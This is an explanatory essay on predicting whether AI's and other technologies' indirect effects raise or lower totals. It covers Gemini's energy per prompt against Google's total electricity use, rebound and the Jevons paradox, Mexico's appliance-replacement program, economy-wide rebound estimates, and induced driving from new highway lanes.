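# Predicting whether AI's indirect effects will be increases or decreases

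## What it means to predict a direction

A second-order effect of a technology is a change that comes from how people, firms and institutions respond to it, rather than from the technology directly. When a new AI model answers a question with less electricity than the old one, the saving is a direct effect. When people then ask more questions, or give the model work that nobody would have paid for at the old price, the extra electricity is a second-order effect, which raises total use. Predicting the sign, or direction, of the combined effect means judging in advance whether the technology will raise or lower the total compared with what would have happened without it, which economists call the counterfactual.

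Google's AI assistant, Gemini, now uses much less electricity per prompt, but the company's total electricity use has risen. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. Google's total electricity use nevertheless rose by 27% in 2024 and another 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Use of the company's models grew over the same period. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes) a month in 2024, about 480 trillion a month in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026.

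### Activity, intensity and the break-even point

Two quantities make up any such total. Activity is how much of something people do, and intensity is how much of a resource each unit of it takes:

total = activity × intensity

Suppose a technology cuts intensity by a share g, and activity grows by a share a. The new total is (1 + a)(1 − g) times the old one, so it exceeds the old one when

a > g / (1 − g)

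| Saving per unit (g) | Growth in activity that cancels it |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

The percentage growth in use needed to cancel out a saving is always larger than the percentage saved, and for big savings it is much larger. If each unit takes half as much, a saving of 50%, use has to grow by 100% to reach the old total. If each prompt takes one thirty-third of the electricity, as with Gemini, there have to be 33 times as many prompts.

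He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, use the same rule to estimate what AI does to the energy use of offices, factories and freight. They write the change in energy as

ΔE = αE[(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + E_new

where E is the energy that AI could affect, η is the saving per unit (g above), ε is the growth in activity (a above), and α is the extent of adoption, from 0 to 1. Adoption scales the part of the formula that comes from existing activity but cannot change its sign: if full adoption would raise energy use, half adoption raises it half as much. E_new stands for activities that did not exist before AI. It can only add, so a forecaster who leaves it out may predict a fall where the total in fact rises.

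How much activity grows depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another. If a 10% price cut leads people to use 5% more, the elasticity of use with respect to price is 0.5, ignoring the minus sign. If a small saving in a resource lowers the price by the same percentage, total use of the resource rises when this elasticity is above 1, which is known as backfire or the Jevons paradox. The price often falls by less than that. Electricity is only one of the costs of running a model, so a large cut in electricity per prompt may lower the price only a little.

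The identity also requires activity and intensity to refer to the same thing, and intensity to be an average over all of it. Published figures often don't meet this condition. Multiplying Google's figures, about 49 times as many tokens and one thirty-third of the energy per prompt, does not show that its energy use rose by half between 2024 and 2025. Pichai's token count covers all of Google's products, while the energy figure is for the median text prompt to one of them. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the picture of typical use, but those prompts still count toward the total. Google also warns in *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* that the figure may change as models and users' behavior change.

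The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that energy per AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold a year, but that generating video, working through long chains of reasoning or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Even a few such tasks can raise total energy use, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 simple queries use one unit of energy each. A year later, a simple query uses a tenth of a unit, but ten of every 1,000 tasks are agent tasks that use 100 units each, so 1,000 tasks now use 1,099 units. The median task uses a tenth as much energy as before, but the average task uses about 10% more, even though the number of tasks hasn't changed.

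### Growth over time, causal effect and harm

People who report a rising total often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that the total grew, that the technology caused the growth, and that the growth was bad.

A hypothetical delivery firm makes 100 deliveries a day and burns one unit of fuel on each. Its business is growing, and even without new software it would make 150 deliveries a day in five years. The firm buys route-planning software that cuts fuel per delivery by 20%, and the lower cost brings in ten more deliveries a day.

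| | Today | In five years, without the software | In five years, with the software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries | 100 | 150 | 160 |
| Fuel per delivery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Total fuel | 100 | 150 | 128 |

Fuel use has risen by 28%, but it is 22 units lower than it would have been without the software. Anyone who applied the break-even rule to the change over time would wrongly blame the software for the rise, because deliveries are up 60% and growth of 25% is enough to cancel a 20% saving. The rule gives the direction of the technology's effect only if a is the growth that the technology caused, which here is ten deliveries on top of 150, or about 7%. The opposite mistake is just as easy. If deliveries would have fallen to 60 a day without the software, but the cheaper service held them at 90, fuel use would fall from 100 to 72 and still be 12 units higher than without the software.

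So Google's rising electricity bill is not by itself evidence that efficiency backfired. People may be using Gemini more because its answers got better, or because Google put it into more products, and some of that would have happened with no efficiency gain. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) estimates that more efficient hardware and software, together with purchases of clean energy, avoided over 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025. Google's emissions still rose by 18% that year, which is consistent with the estimate because the 58 million tonnes are measured against a scenario in which Google took no action.

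A great deal depends on what that scenario contains, though. If it assumes that Google would have run the same amount of computing on less efficient machines, then it sets the growth caused by efficiency at zero, and efficiency can only ever come out as a saving. That would be a strange assumption for a product whose energy cost fell so far. Google now shows AI-written summaries to more than 2.5 billion people a month in its search engine, on Pichai's count, and it would probably not have offered them so widely if each had stayed very expensive to produce. (The 58 million tonnes also concern Google's efficiency measures and energy purchases. They are not an estimate of what AI as a whole does to emissions.)

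Predicting that something will increase doesn't settle whether the increase is bad. Masley gives the example of solar panels in *Jevons’ Paradox*. Panels became cheaper partly because each took less energy to make, people bought far more of them, and the industry's total emissions from making panels rose. But a panel in use prevents more emissions than its manufacture causes, by a factor of ten in Masley's rough illustration, so the growth was good for the climate. He thinks AI is more likely than not to turn out the same way, though he says the uncertainty is large. A reader objected in the comments that most of the growth in power use comes from generative AI, while most of the promised savings come from other kinds of deep learning. If one sort of system causes the emissions and another prevents them, adding the two together does not show that the first is worth its energy. The objection's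 method seems right to me, because the counterfactual has to remove the same technology that the claim is about.

Extra use can also have benefits. A household that runs a more efficient air conditioner for longer has a cooler home, and a full account would weigh that benefit against the cost of the electricity.

### How the quantity and the boundary change the sign

In 2025, Google's electricity use rose by 37% and its total emissions by 18%, but its emissions from electricity fell by 3%, Axios reported. Total emissions rose largely because of chip and server manufacturing, which a count based on electricity leaves out. Counting only the electricity AI uses also leaves out its indirect effects on other resources. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) lists among these effects induction, where AI stimulates the consumption of another resource, and obsolescence, where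 it shortens another resource's useful life.

Accounting rules can also reverse the sign. A company can count the emissions of the power grids it draws on, or it can take credit for the clean energy it has bought. For Google's data centers, Elsworth and colleagues report 366 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and 345 in 2024 on the grid basis, and 135 and 94 grams after the credit. Electricity use grew by 27% in 2024, so emissions from electricity rose by about 20% on the grid basis and fell by about 12% with the credit. The prediction "Google's emissions from electricity will fall" doesn't specify the accounting method, so it could be judged right or wrong.

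Even the measured energy use of one prompt depends on what is counted. The figure of 0.24 watt-hours includes the host computer, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling and other overhead. The same team got 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centers. This choice affects the size of the estimate but not the direction of change, as long as everyone counts the same things each time. If a company reported the narrow figure one year and the wide figure the next, its energy per prompt would appear to more than double when nothing had changed.

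Widening the boundary from one industry to the whole economy can shrink an effect or reverse its sign. Electricity use in AI-focused data centers grew by 50% in 2025, on the IEA's figures. It grew by 17% in all data centers, while electricity demand worldwide grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In this case the increase only gets smaller. In the model of He and colleagues, the sign changes. Full adoption of AI in the United States saves 0.22 quads of energy a year in commercial buildings (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, or about 293 terawatt-hours), but adds 1.25 quads in industry and 1.12 in transport. A forecast based only on commercial buildings would therefore predict a decrease, while one covering all three sectors would predict an increase of roughly two quads. These figures are model outputs, and the assumed responses come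 from research on technologies other than AI, because no estimates for AI in these sectors exist yet.

The period matters for a similar reason. He and colleagues expect savings per unit, and the extra use that follows directly from them, to appear within ordinary planning horizons. New kinds of activity, and the replacement of old products by new ones, take decades, and their headline number excludes both. A one-year forecast and a twenty-year forecast can therefore have opposite signs and both be correct, so a usable forecast needs a stated quantity, boundary, date and counterfactual.

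### When the sign matters for a decision

Between 2009 and 2012, Mexico's government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared the results with the forecasts, using the billing records of all the country's residential customers. New refrigerators cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what analysts had predicted, but new air conditioners increased it.

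The forecasts got the size of the change wrong for refrigerators and its direction wrong for air conditioners. In summer, households with a new air conditioner used over 20 kilowatt-hours a month more than before. An earlier version of the study, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2012), in *The Economics of Household Energy Efficiency*, explains the difference. Most households leave a refrigerator plugged in all day and have little room to use it more, but they can easily run an air conditioner for longer instead of using fans or opening windows. Buyers may also choose a larger machine. The engineering models behind the forecasts ignored these responses.

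If a subsidy saves a quarter of the expected electricity, each kilowatt-hour saved costs four times as much as planned, but the subsidy still reduces electricity use. If the subsidy raises electricity use, spending more on it makes things worse. This is the main reason to care about the sign separately from the size. But a policy also has to save enough to justify its cost, so a forecast with the right sign and the wrong size can still lead a government to the wrong choice. Davis and colleagues estimated that the Mexican program cost about $500 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, so someone who values avoiding a ton at less than that would have rejected the program even though it reduced electricity use overall.

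*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) distinguishes Type S errors, where a statistically significant estimate has the wrong sign, from Type M errors, where it has the wrong magnitude. In one example, a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents appeared to have more daughters, 56% against 48% for everyone else. Earlier research suggests that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. If it were 0.3 points, a significant result from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would exaggerate the effect 25-fold on average.

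Sign errors of this sort are common when the true effect is small compared with the noise. In forecasts of a total, this happens near the break-even point, where getting the sign wrong usually does little harm, since a total that rises by 1% is not much worse than one that falls by 1%. The error about the Mexican air conditioners is more worrying because the forecasters left out a response altogether, and more data of the kind they already had would not have revealed the omission.

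Some decisions do not depend on the direction of AI's indirect effects. A grid operator connecting a new data center needs to know how much power the site will draw, and the cable has to be the same size whether or not AI lowers energy use elsewhere in the economy. A tax on emissions doesn't depend on the direction either, because it makes emissions more expensive whether an efficient machine raises or lowers them, whereas a subsidy for that machine relies on it lowering the total. Davis and colleagues point out that taxing the harm directly would be more efficient than subsidizing appliances, though governments cannot always get such a tax passed.

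## When efficiency savings turn into higher use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist Jevons argued that better engines and furnaces would make Britain burn more coal. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel economically meant using less of it. In his example, if a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the larger number of furnaces burns more coal in total than before.

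In 1936 Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), but the economist Khazzoom revived its point about efficiency in 1980. He argued that rules requiring efficient cars and household appliances could save less energy than expected, because an efficient machine costs less to run. Brookes applied the argument to whole economies, and in 1990 he criticized energy efficiency as a remedy for the greenhouse effect. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, found that standard growth theory does not rule out backfire.

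### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

When a driver buys a car that uses less gasoline per mile, each mile costs her less, so she drives more. The gasoline she burns on the extra miles is direct rebound. If she has money left over and spends it on a flight, the jet fuel is indirect rebound. If millions of people buy such cars, demand for gasoline falls, its price drops, and people who kept their old cars burn more of it. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) calls this macroeconomic rebound. Economy-wide rebound is the net result of all these responses.

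The size of any of them is a share of the saving that engineers expected:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

If engineers expect to save 100 units of energy and the actual saving is 60, rebound is 40%. If energy use rises by 20 units instead, the saving is −20 and rebound is 120%, which is called backfire. Rebound is negative if the economy saves more than engineers expected.

### The threshold for backfire

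Let S be the amount of a service, such as miles driven or loads washed, and let A be the efficiency, meaning the amount of service that one unit of energy provides. Energy use is then E = S / A. For small changes, the percentage change in energy use is the percentage change in S minus the percentage change in A. Dividing by the change in A gives

η(E) = η(S) − 1

where η(E) is the elasticity of energy use with respect to efficiency, and η(S) is the elasticity of demand for the service with respect to efficiency. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes rebound as 1 + η(E), so direct rebound is simply η(S). If a 1% gain in efficiency leads people to use 0.3% more of the service, energy use falls by 0.7% and rebound is 30%. Backfire begins where η(S) passes 1.

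People respond to efficiency mainly because it makes the service cheaper, and how much cheaper depends on energy's share of the price. If energy makes up a tenth of the price, a 1% gain in efficiency lowers the price by only about 0.1%. With s for energy's share and e for the price elasticity of demand (ignoring the minus sign),

direct rebound ≈ s × e

so backfire requires e to be greater than 1/s. If energy is a tenth of the cost, the price elasticity has to pass 10.

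A hypothetical laundry and smelter both charge $10 a unit. Electricity accounts for $1 of the laundry's price and $9 of the smelter's. New equipment halves the electricity used per unit, both firms pass the whole saving on to customers, and demand for each firm's output has a price elasticity of 2.

| | Laundry | Smelter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price before | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Price after | $9.50 | $5.50 |
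| Units sold (100 before) | 111 | 331 |
| Electricity use (100 before) | 55 | 165 |
| Rebound | 11% | 231% |

The equipment improves by the same proportion and the customers are equally sensitive to price, but the laundry uses 45% less electricity and the smelter 65% more. (The laundry's rebound is lower than s × e would suggest, because that formula holds only for small changes.)

Lemoine (2018), in *General Equilibrium Rebound from Energy Efficiency Innovation*, derives a similar condition for Jevons's blast furnaces. Coal use rises through cheaper iron alone only if buyers switch to the cheaper product much more readily than recent economic models assume. This may have been plausible for British iron, because buyers switch between two suppliers of iron more easily than between iron and something else, so cheaper British iron could take customers from foreign producers. But some of the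 extra coal burned in Britain would then have replaced fuel burned abroad.

### Estimates for households and cars

Stern reads most estimates of direct rebound as positive and modest. The energy economist Borenstein examined car fuel economy and lighting and concluded that backfire was unlikely in either, though rebound would probably reduce the savings significantly. Galvin compared European households' efficiency gains with their subsequent energy use and estimated rebound at 18%. Stern objects that incomes and energy prices also affect household energy use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of efficiency. A single appliance can still backfire, as air conditioners did in Mexico's replacement program.

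Estimates rise when researchers add indirect rebound. Chitnis and Sorrell combined a model of British household spending with data on the emissions behind each product. They estimated combined direct and indirect rebound at 41% for more efficient use of gas in the home, 48% for electricity and 78% for vehicle fuel. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) summarizes a model of Austrian households by Kulmer and Seebauer, in which direct rebound is only 8 to 12% but economy-wide rebound is 65%.

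### Estimates for whole economies

Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 estimates of economy-wide rebound. Twenty-one came from computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations describing an economy's producers, consumers and trade. The modeler solves the equations with and without an efficiency gain, then compares energy use.

| Method | Estimates | Mean rebound |
| --- | --- | --- |
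| Computable general equilibrium models | 21 | 58% |
| Other macroeconomic models | 4 | 62% |
| Statistical analysis of past data | 4 | 104% |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% |

The reviewers conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings, though they call the means crude indicators. The 104% mean is especially fragile because it appears to include a short-run estimate of 90% from a study by Adetutu and colleagues, whose long-run estimate was −36%. Using the long-run estimate instead would lower the mean to about 73%.

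Results also depend heavily on the economy. In two similarly designed models, a 5% efficiency gain throughout industry produces rebound of over 130% in Scotland but about 30% in the United Kingdom as a whole. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to electricity exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so it can find new buyers when its electricity gets cheaper, whereas the United Kingdom exports little.

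In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) tried to rely on fewer assumptions. They used monthly and quarterly American data on energy use, energy prices and economic output. When energy use fell in a way that prices, output and past trends could not explain, they counted the fall as an efficiency gain and tracked what happened next. Energy use dropped sharply at first but had climbed back after four years, a rebound of about 100%. In *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021) added four European countries and more variables, such as exchange rates and unemployment. Santetti reports that their rebound estimates ran from 78% to 101%.

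Santetti used US data from 1976 to 2024 and let the relationships between the variables change over time. He calculated rebound at six business-cycle peaks. In his main monthly model, the median estimates ranged from 76% to 87% after one year and from 97% to 100% after three. Only the estimate for the 1990 peak passed 100%, by a fraction of a percentage point.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Santetti removed the long-run trend from energy use before estimating his model. A series without a trend tends to return to its average after any disturbance, and once the effect of the disturbance has faded to zero, his formula gives a rebound of 100%, whatever the cause. For example, an unusually mild winter can lower energy use without much change in output or oil prices, and energy use recovers the next year. A model with only those three variables could mistake the mild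 winter for an efficiency gain followed by complete rebound. Stern, a coauthor of the two earlier studies, accepts that it is easy to question whether his own method has identified efficiency gains at all.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is only about what to count. In the Austrian model, direct rebound of around 10% and economy-wide rebound of 65% are both correct, because most of the rebound happens outside the use that became more efficient. For example, a study of how much people drive cannot measure the effect of cheaper gasoline on everyone else.

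The remaining disagreement is about methods. In 2013 Gillingham and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that claims of backfire were a distraction and that economy-wide rebound was at most 60%. Supporters of larger estimates complained in the Breakthrough Institute's *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* that a later review by some of the same economists neglected much of the rebound from firms' production. Stern criticizes both camps. He argues that most statistical studies hold some prices fixed and do not credibly isolate the effect of efficiency, while general equilibrium models are consistent with theory but seldom well tested against data. Turner got results ranging from negative rebound to backfire by changing the assumed parameters in one such model of the United Kingdom.

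In *A reply to key comments on our rebound article and blog post*, Cullenward and Koomey concluded that Saunders's estimates for American industries were "wholly without support" because his data did not match his model. *Rebound Critics Misfire*, a defense of Saunders published by the Breakthrough Institute, answered that such estimates depend on how energy prices vary over time, not on their level in any one place. That answer works only if the recorded prices rose and fell with the prices firms actually paid.

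Van Benthem found that developing countries use about as much energy per unit of output as rich countries did at the same income, even though many of the products they buy are far more efficient. A large rebound could have offset the savings, but so could income growth from other causes, because people buy more energy-intensive goods as they get richer. Hart built a model to separate the two causes and attributed about half of the lost savings to rebound.

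### How a modeler's equation can fix the sign

Many economy-wide estimates are based on a production function, an equation for how much firms can make from given amounts of energy, labor and capital. Its most important property here is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. In a Leontief function, σ is 0, so firms need inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per truck. In a Cobb-Douglas function, σ is 1. In a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, the modeler can choose any fixed value.

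In a simple version of Saunders's model, which Stern sets out, the price of energy and the amount of capital stay the same while output can grow. Short-run rebound is then

rebound = σ / (1 − energy's share of costs)

If energy is 10% of costs, the three functions give these results:

| Production function | σ | Rebound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leontief | 0 | 0% |
| CES | 0.3 | 33% |
| CES | 0.7 | 78% |
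| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 111% |
| CES | 1.2 | 133% |

A model with a Leontief function will therefore show no rebound, and one with a Cobb-Douglas function will show backfire, before anyone looks at data on how firms respond. Saunders (2008), in *Fuel conserving (and using) production functions*, compared eight functions and warned that researchers can inadvertently determine the result by choosing one. A CES function avoids this only if the value of σ comes from good evidence. Stern cites research that puts σ between 0.6 and 1 for the whole economy, a range that includes both savings and backfire.

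*The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Saunders had met the problem in an early production function of his own, which put no limit on how far energy could replace other inputs. In theory, a firm could make things out of energy alone. In practice, making steel, for example, also requires ore and machines, and Saunders moved on to functions that restrict substitution.

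The same difficulty affects some of the best-known estimates. Rausch and Schwerin put rebound in the United States at 102% for 1960 to 2011, and Stern considers their calibration probably the most credible so far. But their model assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship between energy and capital in the long run. When efficiency gains come from cheaper equipment, energy use in the model rises whatever values the parameters take.

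Adetutu's long-run figure of −36% arises in a similar way. In that study's equation, energy use in one year depends so strongly on energy use the year before that any long-run effect must be about 13 times the short-run effect. Short-run rebound of 90% leaves a tenth of the expected saving, and 13 times that is more than the whole expected saving, so long-run rebound has to be negative.

### Lemoine's conditions for a whole economy

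Lemoine worked out when theory can determine the direction even if all prices can change. His model economy has any number of industries that make consumer goods from energy and labor, and an energy industry that also uses energy. Besides σ, the model has a second elasticity, ε, which measures how readily households switch between goods when prices change.

Suppose one industry becomes more efficient. If prices stayed the same, rebound would equal σ, so Leontief production would give no rebound and σ above 1 would give backfire. But the industry's product gets cheaper and households buy more of it, which raises the industry's energy use if ε is larger than σ. With a fixed supply of labor, the change in wages usually has the opposite effect. The energy industry also shrinks or grows to match demand, and because it uses energy itself, it amplifies any change in the other industries' energy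 use.

Lemoine proves several results about the sign for the case where the total supply of labor is fixed:

- If all the consumer-goods industries are alike, an efficiency gain in one of them raises total energy use when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1.
- If they differ slightly in how efficiently they use energy, total use still falls when σ is no larger than ε and both are below 1. It rises when σ is at least as large as ε and both are above 1.
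- A gain in the energy industry itself can backfire even when σ is below 1, because it makes energy cheaper for everyone else.

In other cases the direction can depend on whether the industry was already more efficient than average.

Using American data and setting ε at 0.9, Lemoine estimates that a 1% efficiency gain in all industries outside energy supply would lower total energy use by 0.58%, with rebound of 28%. Rebound is 80% for a gain in the energy industry alone and 38% for a gain in all industries. Efficiency gains backfire in only five industries, which are in electronics, metals and water transportation and are the only ones with an estimated σ above 1. Rebound is slightly negative in construction and hospitals.

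These estimates are much less certain than the theorems. The central estimate of σ for the energy industry is about 0.4, but its standard error is above 10, and Lemoine says it is entirely plausible that efficiency gains there would backfire. His main model also assumes that efficiency gains are free. If firms have to give up some labor productivity to get them, many of the price and wage effects reverse, and total savings are likely to be larger. Jevons, quoted in *Quotes, data and comments*, gave a similar warning about the cost of buying and maintaining a better engine. So an invention that lowers costs is likely to cause more rebound than a rule that forces firms to buy expensive equipment.

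### Why the sign can change over time

Demand responds strongly to a lower price at first, then weakly as it nears saturation. A household that can afford to heat only one room will probably heat the others if heating gets cheaper. Once the whole home is comfortable, a better boiler mostly saves fuel, since few people want their home much warmer. Cheaper lighting likewise increases use while there are still dark rooms to light.

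A hypothetical household shows how saturation can reverse the effect of efficiency. It would use ten hours of light a day if light were free and none at $1 an hour, with demand falling in a straight line between those prices. Energy is the only cost of light and the price of energy is constant, so cutting the energy a lamp needs cuts the price of an hour of light by the same proportion.

| Price per hour of light | Hours per day | Energy use (index) |
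| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.90 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $0.70 | 3 | 2.1 |
| $0.50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| $0.30 | 7 | 2.1 |
| $0.10 | 9 | 0.9 |

Better lamps raise energy use until the price reaches 50 cents, and after that they lower it. An economist who measured backfire in the early years and assumed it would continue would wrongly predict that later improvements would also raise energy use.

In this example, energy use is proportional to the household's spending on light, so a change in spending shows whether energy use has risen or fallen. Tsao and colleagues found that spending on lighting had stayed a constant share of GDP for three centuries, despite enormous gains in the efficiency of lamps. Stern points out that direct rebound was 100% if demand for light grows in proportion to income and efficiency explains the whole fall in the price of light. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that demand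 for light saturates. A living room can have enough light, but people went on to light streets, shops and offices too.

Comparisons between countries fit the saturation explanation better, though they don't prove it. An earlier study by Brockway and others used the same method for three countries and estimated rebound of 13% in the United States and the United Kingdom but 208% in China, where many households and firms had more unmet demand. However, the range for China had a lower bound of 55% and no upper bound, and the reviewers suggest another explanation, which is that rebound is larger in energy-intensive economies that export a lot.

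The sign can also change without any saturation, because energy's share of the price shrinks as efficiency improves. Suppose the smelter keeps halving its electricity per unit while its other costs stay at $1 and the price elasticity stays at 2. Its electricity use rises from 100 to 165, 237 and 277 after the first three halvings. The fourth lowers it to 256, because electricity is by then only about half of the price and halving it again attracts too few customers to offset the saving. The latest improvement has therefore reduced electricity use, even though the four together have raised it. Total use doesn't fall below the original 100 until the seventh halving.

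New uses can make energy consumption grow again. In Hart's model, as energy becomes more productive, the most energy-intensive goods get cheaper fastest, and consumers start buying things they could not afford before. A family whose house is already warm may not turn up the thermostat when it gets a more efficient boiler, but it may decide it can now afford to heat a swimming pool.

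## What road building shows about induced travel

Induced travel is the extra driving that people do because driving has become faster, cheaper or easier. It resembles rebound, except that a new or wider road mainly saves drivers time rather than money. The evidence is also better than for most kinds of rebound, because governments have counted lanes and vehicles in hundreds of cities for decades.

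### How a wider road fills up

The economist Downs argued in *The Law of Peak-Hour Expressway Congestion* (1962) that peak-hour congestion on a city's commuter expressways rises to meet maximum capacity. He later described the mechanism in Brookings' *Traffic*. Suppose a city doubles the capacity of a jammed expressway overnight. Traffic moves quickly the next day. As people hear about it, drivers who had been leaving early or late to avoid the jam return to the peak, others switch from slower routes, and some train commuters start driving. Downs called this triple convergence and thought it would soon bring peak congestion back to its earlier level.

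He still saw benefits in the new lanes. More people can travel at the hour they prefer, the worst of the jam may be shorter, and other routes may clear.

Only part of this is extra driving. Someone who leaves at eight instead of ten covers the same distance, and someone who changes route may cover slightly more or less, but someone who used to take the train adds a whole car trip. Slower responses add more driving. Once travel is faster, people can take jobs farther from home, and some move to the city because it is easier to get around. Duranton and Turner found in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011) that 10% more interstate highway makes the average commute in American metropolitan areas about 1% longer. They had earlier estimated that 10% more road raises an area's population by 1.3% after ten years and 2% after twenty.

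### Measuring the response

Duranton and Turner used data on 228 metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to estimate the elasticity of driving with respect to lanes, which is the percentage change in driving for each 1% increase in lanes. They compared the distance vehicles drove on each area's interstates with the interstates' lane kilometers. A 10-kilometer highway with four lanes has 40 lane kilometers, so widening a road counts as well as building one.

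Cities with more lanes have more traffic, but that could be because governments build roads where they expect traffic, which would make the elasticity look too high. Governments may also build roads to prop up declining cities, which would make it look too low. Controlling for population, climate and terrain does not fully remove these biases, because planners may know things about a city that are not in the data.

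The economists' solution was to use instruments, which are variables that predict how many lanes a city has but have no other connection with how much people drive there now. They chose three:

- the interstate highways in a federal plan of 1947
- the railroads of 1898
- the routes of expeditions that explored the country between 1835 and 1850

Many old railroads later became roads, and highway engineers often followed the easy routes that explorers had found. A railroad company in 1898 is unlikely to have anticipated car traffic a century later. The 1947 plan is more recent, but it was meant to connect the main cities of the day and serve national defense, and the length of highway planned for a city was not correlated with how fast the city was growing. Large cities did get more highway in the plan, and they have more traffic anyway, so the method works only with a control for population.

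| Method | Elasticity of interstate driving |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing cities with each other | 0.86 |
| Comparing ten-year changes in lanes and driving | 1.00 |
| Using the three historical instruments | 1.03 |

The instruments raised the estimate, which suggests that governments had been adding lanes where demand for driving was relatively weak. Duranton and Turner prefer an estimate of 1.03 and argue that three methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to agree by chance.

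The estimates agree less closely than they appear to in the table. Used alone, the 1947 plan gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railroads give 1.03, and the expeditions give 0.75, though the expeditions predict lanes least well. With the plan and the railroads together, the estimate falls from 1.18 for 1983 to 0.93 for 2003, but this decline could be chance. The 95% confidence interval around 1.03 runs from about 0.81 to 1.25. Earlier studies, mostly of smaller areas, generally found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. For major urban roads other than interstates, Duranton and Turner estimated 0.67 to 0.89, but they could only compare cities because their instruments do not predict where those roads are.

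They tested two further implications. If drivers fill whatever road space is free, running more buses should not reduce traffic, since other drivers will replace the people who switch to the bus. They found that buses had no consistent effect on interstate driving. Traffic per lane should also grow fastest where it starts low, and they found that it did.

### Where the extra traffic comes from

Duranton and Turner then estimated how much each source contributes to the extra interstate traffic.

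| Source | Share of the extra traffic |
| --- | --- |
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by households | 9–39% |
| New residents | 5–21% |
| Diversion from other roads | 0–10% |

Adding up the lower and upper estimates shows that the four sources may explain as little as 33% of the extra traffic or as much as 99%. The range for households is wide because the travel survey did not record which roads people used. Diversion matters most for determining whether total traffic rose, because traffic that only changes roads does not add to the total. Even the upper estimate for diversion is small.

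The average metropolitan area's interstates carried about half as much traffic as its other major urban roads in 2003. Based on Duranton and Turner's figures, 10% more interstate lanes would raise interstate traffic by 10.3% and reduce traffic on the other roads by about 0.5%. Total traffic across both would rise by roughly 3%.

Still, new lanes caused only a small part of the growth in traffic. Between 1983 and 2003, the average area's interstate lanes grew by 12% and its interstate traffic by 105%. At an elasticity of 1.03, the added lanes alone would have raised traffic by about 13%.

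### Total driving and traffic per lane

If a city adds 10% more lanes and the elasticity is e, traffic grows by about 10e percent. Traffic per lane grows only if e is above 1, the same threshold as for backfire.

| Elasticity (e) | Change in traffic | Change in traffic per lane |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | +2.9% | −6.5% |
| 0.7 | +6.9% | −2.8% |
| 0.86 | +8.5% | −1.3% |
| 1.03 | +10.3% | +0.3% |
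| 1.25 | +12.7% | +2.4% |

Every estimate implies more driving, regardless of method. Whether traffic per lane rises or falls is much less certain. Duranton and Turner's simplest estimate and their preferred one have opposite signs, and the confidence interval around the preferred one includes both increases and decreases. So the same data can support a confident forecast that new interstates will increase driving, but not one about how crowded each lane will be.

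### Whether more roads reduce delay

Duranton and Turner concluded that new roads are unlikely to relieve congestion. The economist Anas disagrees, arguing in *"Downs's Law" under the lens of theory* (2024) that they treated congestion as the distance driven relative to the length of the roads, whereas urban economists have used the word to mean delay since the 1960s. He adds in *Downs's Law Revisited* (2025) that road length does not measure capacity and that their main equation omits travel time.

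He is right about travel time. The complaint about length is weaker, because lane kilometers do reflect width. A third lane on a two-lane highway raises the figure by half. Traffic per lane is also closely connected with delay in the formula that Anas himself uses:

G = g[1 + 0.15(T/K)⁴]

where G is the time a trip takes, g is the time it would take on an empty road, T is traffic and K is capacity. If traffic and capacity both grow by 10%, T/K stays the same and so does the delay. An elasticity of exactly 1 would therefore mean no relief by Anas's definition either, as long as capacity grows in line with lanes. Much of the disagreement is really about how strongly people respond.

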